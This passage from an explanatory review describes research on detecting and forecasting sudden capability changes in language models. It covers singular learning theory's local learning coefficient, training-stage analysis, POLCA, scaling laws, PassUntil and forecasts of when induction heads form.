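The Mistral models and the base Llama model had a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024. The researchers suspect the training data caused this peak, since the developers released these models in those years and could have included little or no later text. Two similar peaks may therefore have different causes. The distance shows only where the output changes, so the researchers used their knowledge of tokenisers and release dates to suggest why.

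Analysing circuits would not necessarily have led to the answer sooner. Someone might have found attention heads that respond to the second token of "2021", but that token exists because of the tokeniser, which is outside the network.

### Transitions in temperature

The same method can vary the sampling temperature T. If the model gives token i a score of zᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / the sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ/T)

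Near zero, the model always chooses the token with the highest score. At very high temperatures, it chooses almost uniformly from its entire vocabulary.

Arnold and colleagues found peaks near 0.02 and 0.5 for Pythia 70M, the smallest model they studied. This result comes from a single prompt, an unfinished sentence about measuring drapes. They describe the output as frozen below the first peak, varied but sensible between the two, and random above the second.

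The researchers found that the results depended strongly on the prompt, so these two numbers are not constants of the model. This may be because a model "unfreezes" at a lower temperature when the prompt leaves it with two closely matched options. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 0.05. The model chooses the lower-scoring one 0.7 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.01 and 27 per cent of the time at 0.05. If the scores differ by 1 instead, the same increase occurs between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.

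The researchers checked the peaks against another quantity from physics, heat capacity, which measures how fast average energy changes with temperature. They defined a text's energy as the negative logarithm of its probability at temperature 1, so improbable text has high energy. The average energy changed most sharply near the same two temperatures as the peaks. At very low temperatures, it sometimes fell as the temperature rose, so a little randomness made the whole text more probable. This can happen because the model chooses one token at a time, and the most probable next token can lead into an improbable sentence.

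The transition at 0.5 reveals little about the network. Arnold and colleagues also saw such a transition in a basic model that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores the words around them. They think "crossover" describes it better than "phase transition".

### Change across training

When training time is the variable, the method compares checkpoints. Arnold and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, with 20 prompts from web text and seven very short ones, such as "I" and "?". They also compared the distributions of the weights in each layer's attention components in the same way, so that part of the study examined internal components.

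Both the weights and the text changed rapidly at the very start of training. Weights in different layers then changed quickly at about 20,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000 steps. With L = 6, the text also changed at about 80,000 steps on both sets of prompts, which may be related to the change in one layer's weights.

With L = 1, the short prompts produced peaks near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps. These came from single checkpoints where the output changed severely, then returned to about where it had been. A warning system that compared only neighbouring checkpoints would have given false alarms here, because the model had not moved to a new kind of behaviour. A larger L reduces this problem, since one odd checkpoint among six makes up only a sixth of the average on its side of the comparison.

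But a larger L also delays detection. With L = 6, researchers need six later checkpoints, or about 6,000 more steps of training, to calculate the distance at a given step, so the method locates a change after it has happened.

The timing of some peaks depended on the prompt, which suggests that the model learned different behaviours at different times. Arnold and colleagues imagine automatically monitoring many prompts on different topics, without designing a test for each. That would cover more abilities but also create more chances for error. With 1,000 prompts and 140 checkpoints, there would be 140,000 comparisons. Even if only one in 10,000 produced a peak by chance, researchers would have 14 spurious peaks to investigate.

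### Measuring the space around a solution

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. In the two-layer linear network described earlier, for instance, doubling the weight in one layer and halving it in the other leaves the output unchanged.

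Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient by the volume of good solutions near a given one. Let w* be a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss L, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, in the simplest case,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. (In general there is also a factor involving log ε.) A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many ways to adjust the weights without doing much harm.

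Two loss functions, each with two weights, show the difference. If L = w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If L = w₁²w₂⁴, then λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 16 divides the volume by 16 in the first case but only by 2 in the second. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as complexity because it is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time ε is halved.

When the loss curves upwards in every direction, as in the first example, λ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much lower in networks. The linear network with one weight in each of its two layers has two parameters, but its λ is 1/2 because the loss depends only on the product of the weights. Doubling one weight and halving the other generally changes the weight norm but not λ, so λ describes what the network computes better than the weight norm does.

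Researchers can't measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by disturbing the weights and seeing how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss at the disturbed weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is 1/log n. The disturbed weights come from starting at w* and taking many small training steps, with added noise and a pull that keeps the weights close to w*. If n is 10,000, nβ is about 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.05 gives an estimate of about 54.

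The formula follows from the definition of volume. If V grows as ε^λ, the amount of space with an excess loss close to ε grows as ε^(λ−1). The noisy steps visit weights in proportion to exp(−nβε), so they visit low-loss weights more often. Combining these two factors gives an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ.

Lau and colleagues' estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which theory gives the true value. Nobody knows the true value for an ordinary image classifier, so they compared estimates only between similar networks. The definition assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, which they usually aren't in the middle of training. Researchers apply the formula anyway and check that the results are stable.

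The estimates also take work to obtain. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes trying many sampling settings to find a range in which the estimate does not depend on them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the sampling can take many passes through the data to settle, and proposes a measure of local volume that takes less compute.

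### When a more complex solution wins

Singular learning theory also offers a reason for sudden change. In Bayesian statistics, a learner spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, nearly all the belief is concentrated around the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per example and log is the natural logarithm. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. Since n grows faster than log n, accuracy matters more as the data accumulate.

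Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower than a simple one's, but its coefficient is 5 higher. The complex solution is favoured once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n.

| Examples, n | Gain from lower loss, 0.01n | Cost of complexity, 5 log n | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | Complex |

The switch is fast. The odds favour the simple solution by about ten to one at roughly 260 examples below 4,170, and the complex one by about ten to one at roughly 260 above it. Neither solution changes over this range. Someone who knew the loss and coefficient of both could calculate the switching point in advance, but watching only the current solution would give no warning, as with the first-order transitions described at the start.

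The calculation applies to Bayesian learning, where n is the number of examples. It doesn't predict the step at which gradient descent will move a real network from one solution to another. In very small networks, researchers have seen sudden transitions under both kinds of learning, but how the two kinds of transition are related in general is still unclear.

### Stages in the growth of small transformers

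Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the coefficient to divide training into stages. Their work belongs to developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training. They estimated λ at successive checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in behaviour and structure that might correspond to each stage.

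Their language model had two layers, about 3 million parameters and no MLP blocks.

| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use information about position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed, while λ fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
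| After 17,000 | No significant change identified |

The method placed the formation of induction heads in a separate stage without using a definition of an induction head. The researchers also found that the heads that would later form the circuit began writing to and reading from the same part of the residual stream in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit. This is an early precursor, but the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

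A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. λ fell markedly over the same period. Many weights in the final LayerNorm went to zero, so the output stopped depending on many of the parameters, which may explain part of the fall. A developer who tested only typical inputs would have missed the loss of robustness. The fall in λ would have given them a reason to investigate, but they would still have had to think of trying large inputs.

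Hoogland and colleagues found matching changes for eight of the ten stages in the two models, and similar stages appeared in runs with other seeds. However, the stages are long and the researchers tracked many measures, some of which would probably change during almost any interval. Comparing these matches with those for randomly placed boundaries would show how surprising they are. The researchers did not intervene to test whether changes in λ cause changes in structure, leaving that for future work. Existing theory doesn't fully explain the stages in which λ falls.

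The coefficient has a similar problem to the output method as a warning system, because researchers can recognise a pause in the curve only once they have later checkpoints. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) calculates the coefficient for individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer model. The heads' curves start out similar, then diverge into distinctive shapes for different types of head. A second refinement uses a chosen kind of data in place of the training text to show what a head is specialising in. Researchers can track every head this way without first deciding what each one does, but they still have to work out what a head is doing when its curve changes.

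### Mapping many training runs

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, used simpler internal statistics but many more runs. They trained each network with 40 seeds and calculated 14 general properties of the weights at every checkpoint, including their norm, average and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to map the routes that training can take. The model treats each run as moving between a small number of unseen states, each with its own typical statistics and probabilities of leading to the others.

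For modular addition, the grokking task described earlier, the map had several routes. Some networks went directly from the starting state to the one in which they generalised. Others passed through one or two extra states and took longer, sometimes by thousands of epochs. In the first transition, the weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route and by either 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower routes. Because smaller and larger drops were both associated with delay, a single threshold for the norm would not capture this pattern.

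Hu and colleagues call an extra state a detour if some training runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it generalise later. They removed the detours from modular addition by adding LayerNorm and using smaller training batches, which also made the networks generalise about 30 times faster. They created a detour in an image classifier by removing the parts that normally stabilise its training. Detours therefore depend on how developers train a network as well as on the task.

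The proportion of time networks spent in each state accounted for 97.7 per cent of the variation in how long they took to learn modular addition. Hu and colleagues say that this wasn't a forecast, because they used the states from the whole run. Some of the fit is also close to automatic. If every run lasts 10,000 steps, a network that generalises at step 6,000 must have spent 60 per cent of the run in the states before generalisation. For ordinary image classifiers, whose runs all followed the same route, the proportions explained less than 10 per cent of the variation.

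The map may still be useful for forecasting, because the routes separate early. Researchers could fit it to one group of runs, then use only the first transition of each new run to predict whether it will generalise early or late. Training dozens of copies of the largest models to produce the map would be too expensive. Hu and colleagues suggest testing whether a map from small models works on larger ones.

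Other researchers have since tried the method on language models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) fits a five-state version to the same kind of weight statistics and uses it to compare training runs that received their text in different orders. The states describe broad phases of training and aren't meant to identify particular abilities.

Random matrix theory provides another general statistic, the eigenvalues calculated from a layer's weights. When the weights are random, at the start of training, these eigenvalues fall within a known range. As training strengthens a pattern, one of them can move outside it. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) derives when this happens in a simple linear model from the learning rate and the spread of the starting weights. For a square weight matrix with a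 standard spread and a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that it happens after about 69 steps. The paper reports similar behaviour in networks trained on real data, but the exact calculation requires the strength of the pattern, which language-model developers don't know.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

The loss on individual tokens can reveal jumps that don't appear in the average. But predicting one token may require several skills that the model learns at different times, so even a single token's loss can combine several jumps.

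Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate these effects with a method called POLCA. At each step, training moves the weights a short distance through a space with as many dimensions as there are parameters. POLCA divides this movement into directions and estimates how much each one changed the loss on each example:

change in loss ≈ slope of the example's loss along the direction × distance moved along it

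The full method adds a correction for curvature, which the following calculation omits. Suppose the weights move 0.01 along each of two directions. If an example's loss has a slope of −2 along one and +1.5 along the other, the estimated changes in loss are −0.02 and +0.015. These nearly cancel, so the total falls by only 0.005 and the example's ordinary loss curve looks almost flat.

The researchers choose the directions in which the overall loss has the sharpest curvature at various checkpoints, and discard those that don't reduce the loss over the whole run. For each remaining direction, they add up each example's loss changes over time and group examples whose curves have similar shapes. Examples that improve together along the same direction probably depend on the same skill.

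POLCA was tested on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer is a separate prediction, and some require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by position in the answer, but not by whether they required carrying. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51 per cent of the digits involved one, compared with 97 per cent when the digits were grouped using POLCA.

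About 36 per cent of POLCA's groups also had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. The comparison of carries may overstate POLCA's advantage, because POLCA forms separate groups for each direction and so has more chances to produce one that is nearly pure. But carrying stood out clearly along the second of the main directions, so the result doesn't depend entirely on searching through dozens of directions.

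In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups often corresponded to grammatical patterns. One contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the model improved at phrases that rename a noun, as in "Paris, the capital of France", but got worse at similar-looking phrases in lists. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one group that the researchers could describe in simple grammatical terms.

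Kangaslahti and colleagues take sudden changes as a sign that a model either knows a concept or doesn't. That goes further than their evidence, because a skill can grow steadily inside a network and still produce a sudden drop in loss, as in the linear network described earlier. They also didn't remove or block the directions to test whether the skills depended on them.

POLCA can't give an early warning in its present form because it uses the complete run to select directions, group the examples and locate the breakthroughs. It also needs frequent checkpoints. In the addition experiment, the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps, whereas the public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. The researchers expect less compute-intensive ways of choosing directions would work almost as well on larger models, but fewer checkpoints would make the groups harder to distinguish.

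## Can an ability be forecast from smaller models?

The methods in the previous section examine a model whose training has already begun. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model needs a forecast before training starts, and can base it only on smaller models. Such forecasts work well for loss, but for abilities they work only on some tasks and usually over a short range.

### Forecasting the loss

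A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of small models and extend to larger ones. The most widely used form adds a term for the amount of training data to the formula given earlier for models trained on the same amount of text:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are positive constants estimated from the small models. L∞ is now the loss that would remain however large both the model and its training data became.

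Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a larger model must be trained on less text if the compute budget is fixed. If developers choose the best balance of model size and text, the part of the loss above L∞ is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)), where C is the compute. If a and b were both 0.3, ten times the compute would reduce that part by about 29 per cent.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found that these laws hold even for tiny models, provided researchers tune the models carefully. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. Its accuracy depended mainly on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, with 64 it was recognisable but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million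 parameters, 7.9 per cent of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore harms small models most, which could make the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

### From loss to test scores

To forecast an ability, researchers usually predict the larger model's loss and then convert it into a test score. A common conversion is

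score = u + v × exp(w × loss)

with constants u, v and w fitted to small models.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such a simple relationship holds. They re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into five types.

| Type of scaling | What happens to scores as models improve |
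|---|---|
| Inverse | They get worse |
| Non-monotonic | They change direction |
| Noisy | They improve, but very unevenly |
| Trendless | They show no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | They stay flat and then rise steeply |

The 39 per cent is the share of tasks that fit a simple curve. A better method might forecast a different share. For example, someone who expected an S-shaped curve might have predicted some of the breakthroughs.

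Lourie and colleagues also found that the relationship depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. They compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both sets of models followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text. When the loss was measured on code, the models trained on C4 scored much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 text to code reversed which training collection looked better.

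Small differences between experiments can also change the type of scaling. A second study included ten of the same tasks and used some of the same training text. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which gave models more answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Developers therefore can't assume that a trend from someone else's models will hold for their own.

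### How wrong answers make scores unpredictable

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where multiple-choice tests lose their predictability. They studied five model families on twelve benchmarks, following each question through the calculation of its score:

1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next.
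2. The evaluator discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
3. The model gets the mark if the correct option has the highest probability.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the original probability rose reliably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. After rescaling, only about 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high, and marking the answers right or wrong reduced the share further.

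Rescaling makes a score harder to predict because the score then also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1 per cent and the strongest wrong option 0.5 per cent, while a larger model gives them 4 and 6 per cent. The larger model is four times as likely to produce the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong. To predict this, a forecaster would need to know how the probability of that wrong option changes with model size. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, but that for any given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

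Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them is likely enough to rival the right answer. The Brier score made some jumps look smooth in Schaeffer's earlier work, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because it also depends on the wrong options. The researchers suggest forecasting every wrong option on every question separately, but they have not shown that this is possible.

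### Measuring success rates close to zero

When a model has to write its own answer, listed wrong options can't complicate the score, but small models may fail almost every time. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) address this with PassUntil, a method that samples answers to the same question until one or two are correct. If r correct answers take K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, PassUntil can detect success rates of about one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

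They then extrapolate these tiny rates, using a version of the formula given earlier for exact-match scores:

P(N) = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. A graph of log(−log P) against log N is then a straight line, which researchers can extend to larger models.

Hu and colleagues fitted a curve to each question using models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion. One series of models was trained on computer code, and the other on a mixture of code and general text.

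| Test and training text | Actual success rate | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis), mixture | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The 0.05 per cent error highlighted in the paper's summary is the smallest of the four. The extrapolation is also short. The target model had 1.6 times the parameters of the largest model used for the forecast, and because the amount of training text grew in proportion, it needed about 2.6 times the compute. PassUntil isn't suitable for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing produces enough correct answers to hide small improvements.

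Some abilities also grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. Improvement accelerated with model size on five of them, and on the other three the smallest models succeeded too rarely to tell. The researchers proved that needing several reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits overall improvement.

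They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits for the same task, with the most successful one determining the result. In an invented example, the first circuit succeeds with probability exp(−8/N^0.2) and the second with probability exp(−12/N^0.8), where N is in billions of parameters.

| Parameters | First circuit succeeds | Second circuit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.0003% | Almost never |
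| 1 billion | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| 10 billion | 0.6% | 15% |

A forecast from models with up to 1 billion parameters would extrapolate the first circuit's trend and predict a success rate of 0.6 per cent at 10 billion. The actual rate would be about 15 per cent, because the second circuit would have overtaken the first.

A formula that assumes two circuits fitted the accelerating tasks better than the original, but it had more constants to adjust. Hu and colleagues didn't look for the circuits inside their models, and they describe their test of the idea as superficial.

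### Making an ability appear earlier

PassUntil needs at least a few successes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case in which every available model performs at about chance. They found that the ability appeared in weaker models after fine-tuning on the task than with ordinary prompts, and in still weaker models with more fine-tuning examples.

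They describe the start of an ability with a flat line that bends upwards once the pre-training loss L falls below a threshold E:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score before the bend and A is the slope after it. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

E(n) = k × (log n)^α + C

The researchers fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples and fit a curve to the results, estimating all its constants together. They extend this curve, which they call an emergence law, back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

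To test it, they fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. The researchers then left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could forecast successfully.

| Test | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the earliest successful forecast |
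|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These forecasts are more impressive than extending a curve that is already rising, but the test was retrospective, since the larger models already existed. The researchers chose tasks on which the ability was known to appear, so the test could not measure false alarms. They also used the same four tasks to compare possible formulas for the threshold. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though it used more checkpoints than the earliest successful forecast.

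An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16 per cent of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear when the loss fell by a further 0.15, at around 325 billion parameters. An error of 0.1 would be two-thirds of that fall. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data.

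The researchers don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't use. Comparing the circuits before and after fine-tuning could help distinguish these possibilities.

### Predicting one test from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead of training new ones. Different developers' models gain different amounts of ability from the same compute, so the researchers described each model by its scores on eight standard benchmarks rather than by its compute. These scores are so closely related that, across 77 models, three combined scores captured about 97 per cent of the variation, and a single score for general ability captured nearly 80 per cent.

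The researchers predict accuracy on another task with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)))

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's combined scores, and the other symbols are constants fitted to weaker models. Within a single family, the combined scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

They generally fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 30 models trained with more. Wei and colleagues had called four of the tasks emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level, because too many of the 47 models already had near-perfect scores. With so many models on the graph, the apparent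 jumps became steep but smooth curves. The combined scores predicted the stronger models' results much more accurately than compute did.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions remained accurate. Such prospective tests are rare in research on sudden changes.

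However, the formula requires a new model's benchmark scores, which don't exist until after training. The test therefore shows that results on some tasks predict results on others. It doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen Llama 3.1's abilities before its training began, which would also require predicting the combined scores from compute. The fit also depended on some of the weaker models doing slightly better than chance.

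Other researchers have used simpler tests as stand-ins for harder ones. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such study, which found that emergent abilities are harder to predict than other abilities but not entirely unpredictable.

### Getting more from each token

Several newer methods assume that average loss discards useful information. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) weight each token's loss by how much the token matters for a particular ability. For a mathematics test, for example, the loss on a number might count for more than the loss on "the". They learn the weights from the smaller models in several families and use the weighted loss to predict the larger models' scores.

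In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a worked solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve the problem by itself may still recognise the crucial steps in the solution. The researchers calculate 80 measures, such as how often the next token is among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare tokens or on places where the model is uncertain.

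In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast a model's test scores. NeuNeu takes the scores from the first 20 per cent of training and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. It can learn many shapes of curve from past runs, so the researchers don't have to choose a formula.

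| Method | What the researchers predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss, Ge and colleagues | Larger models in the same families | Typical error of about 3 percentage points |
| Worked solutions, Patel and colleagues | Later scores in a training run, over an 18-fold range of compute | About half the error of existing methods |
| NeuNeu, Hu and colleagues | The last 80 per cent of training, on 66 tasks | Average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve |

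NeuNeu and the methods based on worked solutions mostly forecast later scores in the same training run, so they generally can't be used until the larger model's training has begun. NeuNeu did transfer well between sizes. It learned from models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and also worked on models with up to 12 billion. It outperformed the S-shaped curve even though the curve's forecasts used the true future loss.

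NeuNeu's results support the idea that average loss leaves out information useful for prediction, though more clearly on some tasks than others. On HellaSwag, its average error was 0.5 points with individual token probabilities, 0.9 with past scores alone, and 1.8 with past scores and the average probability. On MMLU, the three errors were almost the same, at 2.0 to 2.1 points. These averages include many periods when scores hardly changed, so a low error doesn't show that NeuNeu can predict a sudden rise.

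Worked solutions can also help developers choose training data. Patel and colleagues used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 text collections by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. Their method matched the accuracy of testing small models directly, with about 10,000 times less compute. The method does forecast across model sizes, but ranking text collections is easier than predicting when an ability will appear.

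### The best score for a given amount of compute

A developer may want to know what anyone could achieve with a certain amount of compute, more than how one particular model will perform. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this with a capability boundary, a score that 98 per cent of models with the same pre-training compute should not exceed. The models studied had been trained further after pre-training, for example to follow instructions, so the boundary includes the effects of that training.

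The researchers fitted S-shaped boundaries to models released in one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On difficult mathematics problems, more new models than expected scored above the boundary, because developers had learned to get better results from the same compute.

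Even a 2-point error can mean that twice as many models exceed the boundary as expected. Accounting for compute reduced the average error only from 3.6 points, with a single fixed score for all amounts of compute, to 2.2 points, with the S-shaped boundary. Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they were forecasting across time, not to larger models.

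### Forecasting when runs differ by chance

Forecasts are less reliable if training the same model again could produce a different result. Zhao and colleagues showed in their experiments on addition that a jump between two model sizes may reflect only a gradual rise in the share of training runs that succeed.

Suppose that 60 per cent of runs at a certain size score 90 and the rest score 10. The average is 58, but no individual run scores close to that. A forecaster could at best estimate the chance that a run will score high. To do this, researchers would train many models at each of several small sizes, measure how the share of high-scoring runs grows with size, and extrapolate that share to larger models. Estimating a share of 30 per cent with a standard error of 10 points would take about 20 runs at each size, which is practical only for small models.

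Most of the forecasts above don't account for this. Snell and colleagues, for example, used checkpoints from a single run of the 3-billion-parameter model. Their uncertainty estimates reflect how closely the curve fits the data, not how much the threshold might move with another seed.

### Could circuits in small models predict larger ones?

None of these studies measured a circuit in small models and used it to forecast the size at which an ability would appear. Hu and colleagues came closest, but they inferred their two circuits from test scores. Snell and colleagues call research on model internals a promising way to understand and predict emergent abilities, and suggest it could complement their own method.

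One obstacle is that a small model may not contain the circuit. A one-layer transformer can't form an ordinary induction head, so measuring induction heads in one-layer models of increasing width would give zero every time, with no trend to extend. Researchers might instead track simpler parts of the circuit, such as copying or matching, which could develop in smaller models than the complete mechanism does. Tigges and colleagues found similar circuits in Pythia models of different sizes after similar amounts of training, which is somewhat encouraging, but those circuits were for simple abilities that the small models also had.

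In the invented example with two circuits, the second circuit succeeds less than 2 per cent as often as the first at 1 billion parameters, so it has almost no effect on the score. If researchers could measure it separately at several small sizes, they would see its success rate growing much faster than the first's and could estimate when it would overtake the first. But they would have to find the circuit while it contributes almost nothing to the model's performance.

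## Which signal warns earlier on the same training run?

Few researchers have applied internal and whole-model measures to the same training runs and scored them in the same way, which is necessary to find out which warns earlier. Barez and colleagues judge nearly all the evidence for internal early warning to be retrospective, and they argue against treating such signals as reliable until the signals pass prospective tests.

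Induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the input, is the best-tested case. Researchers have tried to predict its onset from the training settings, the loss, and the previous-token head that the induction circuit depends on.

### A formula based on the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a forecast that developers could make before training starts. They fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, six of them from the Pythia family:

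steps until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23 per cent, but the model processes about 55 per cent more tokens before the heads form. Model size made no detectable difference.

The forecasts correlated at 0.986 with the number of tokens the models had processed when the heads began to form. Part of that agreement is automatic, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step, and the tokens per step were known in advance and varied several-thousandfold between models. In a harder test, the formula predicted the number of steps for models left out of the fit. It accounted for between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation, depending on which models were excluded.

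Aoyama and colleagues also trained models with three seeds at each of six settings. Converting their averages from logarithms to steps gives a rough idea of the typical error.

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Steps, from the formula | Steps, average of three seeds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | −23% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | −2% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | −13% |
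| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | −37% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | +34% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | −5% |

The formula is accurate enough for a developer to predict whether induction heads will form after 1,000 steps or 10,000, but its estimates can be off by a third. It also leaves out the learning rate, which was the same in all the models the researchers trained themselves.

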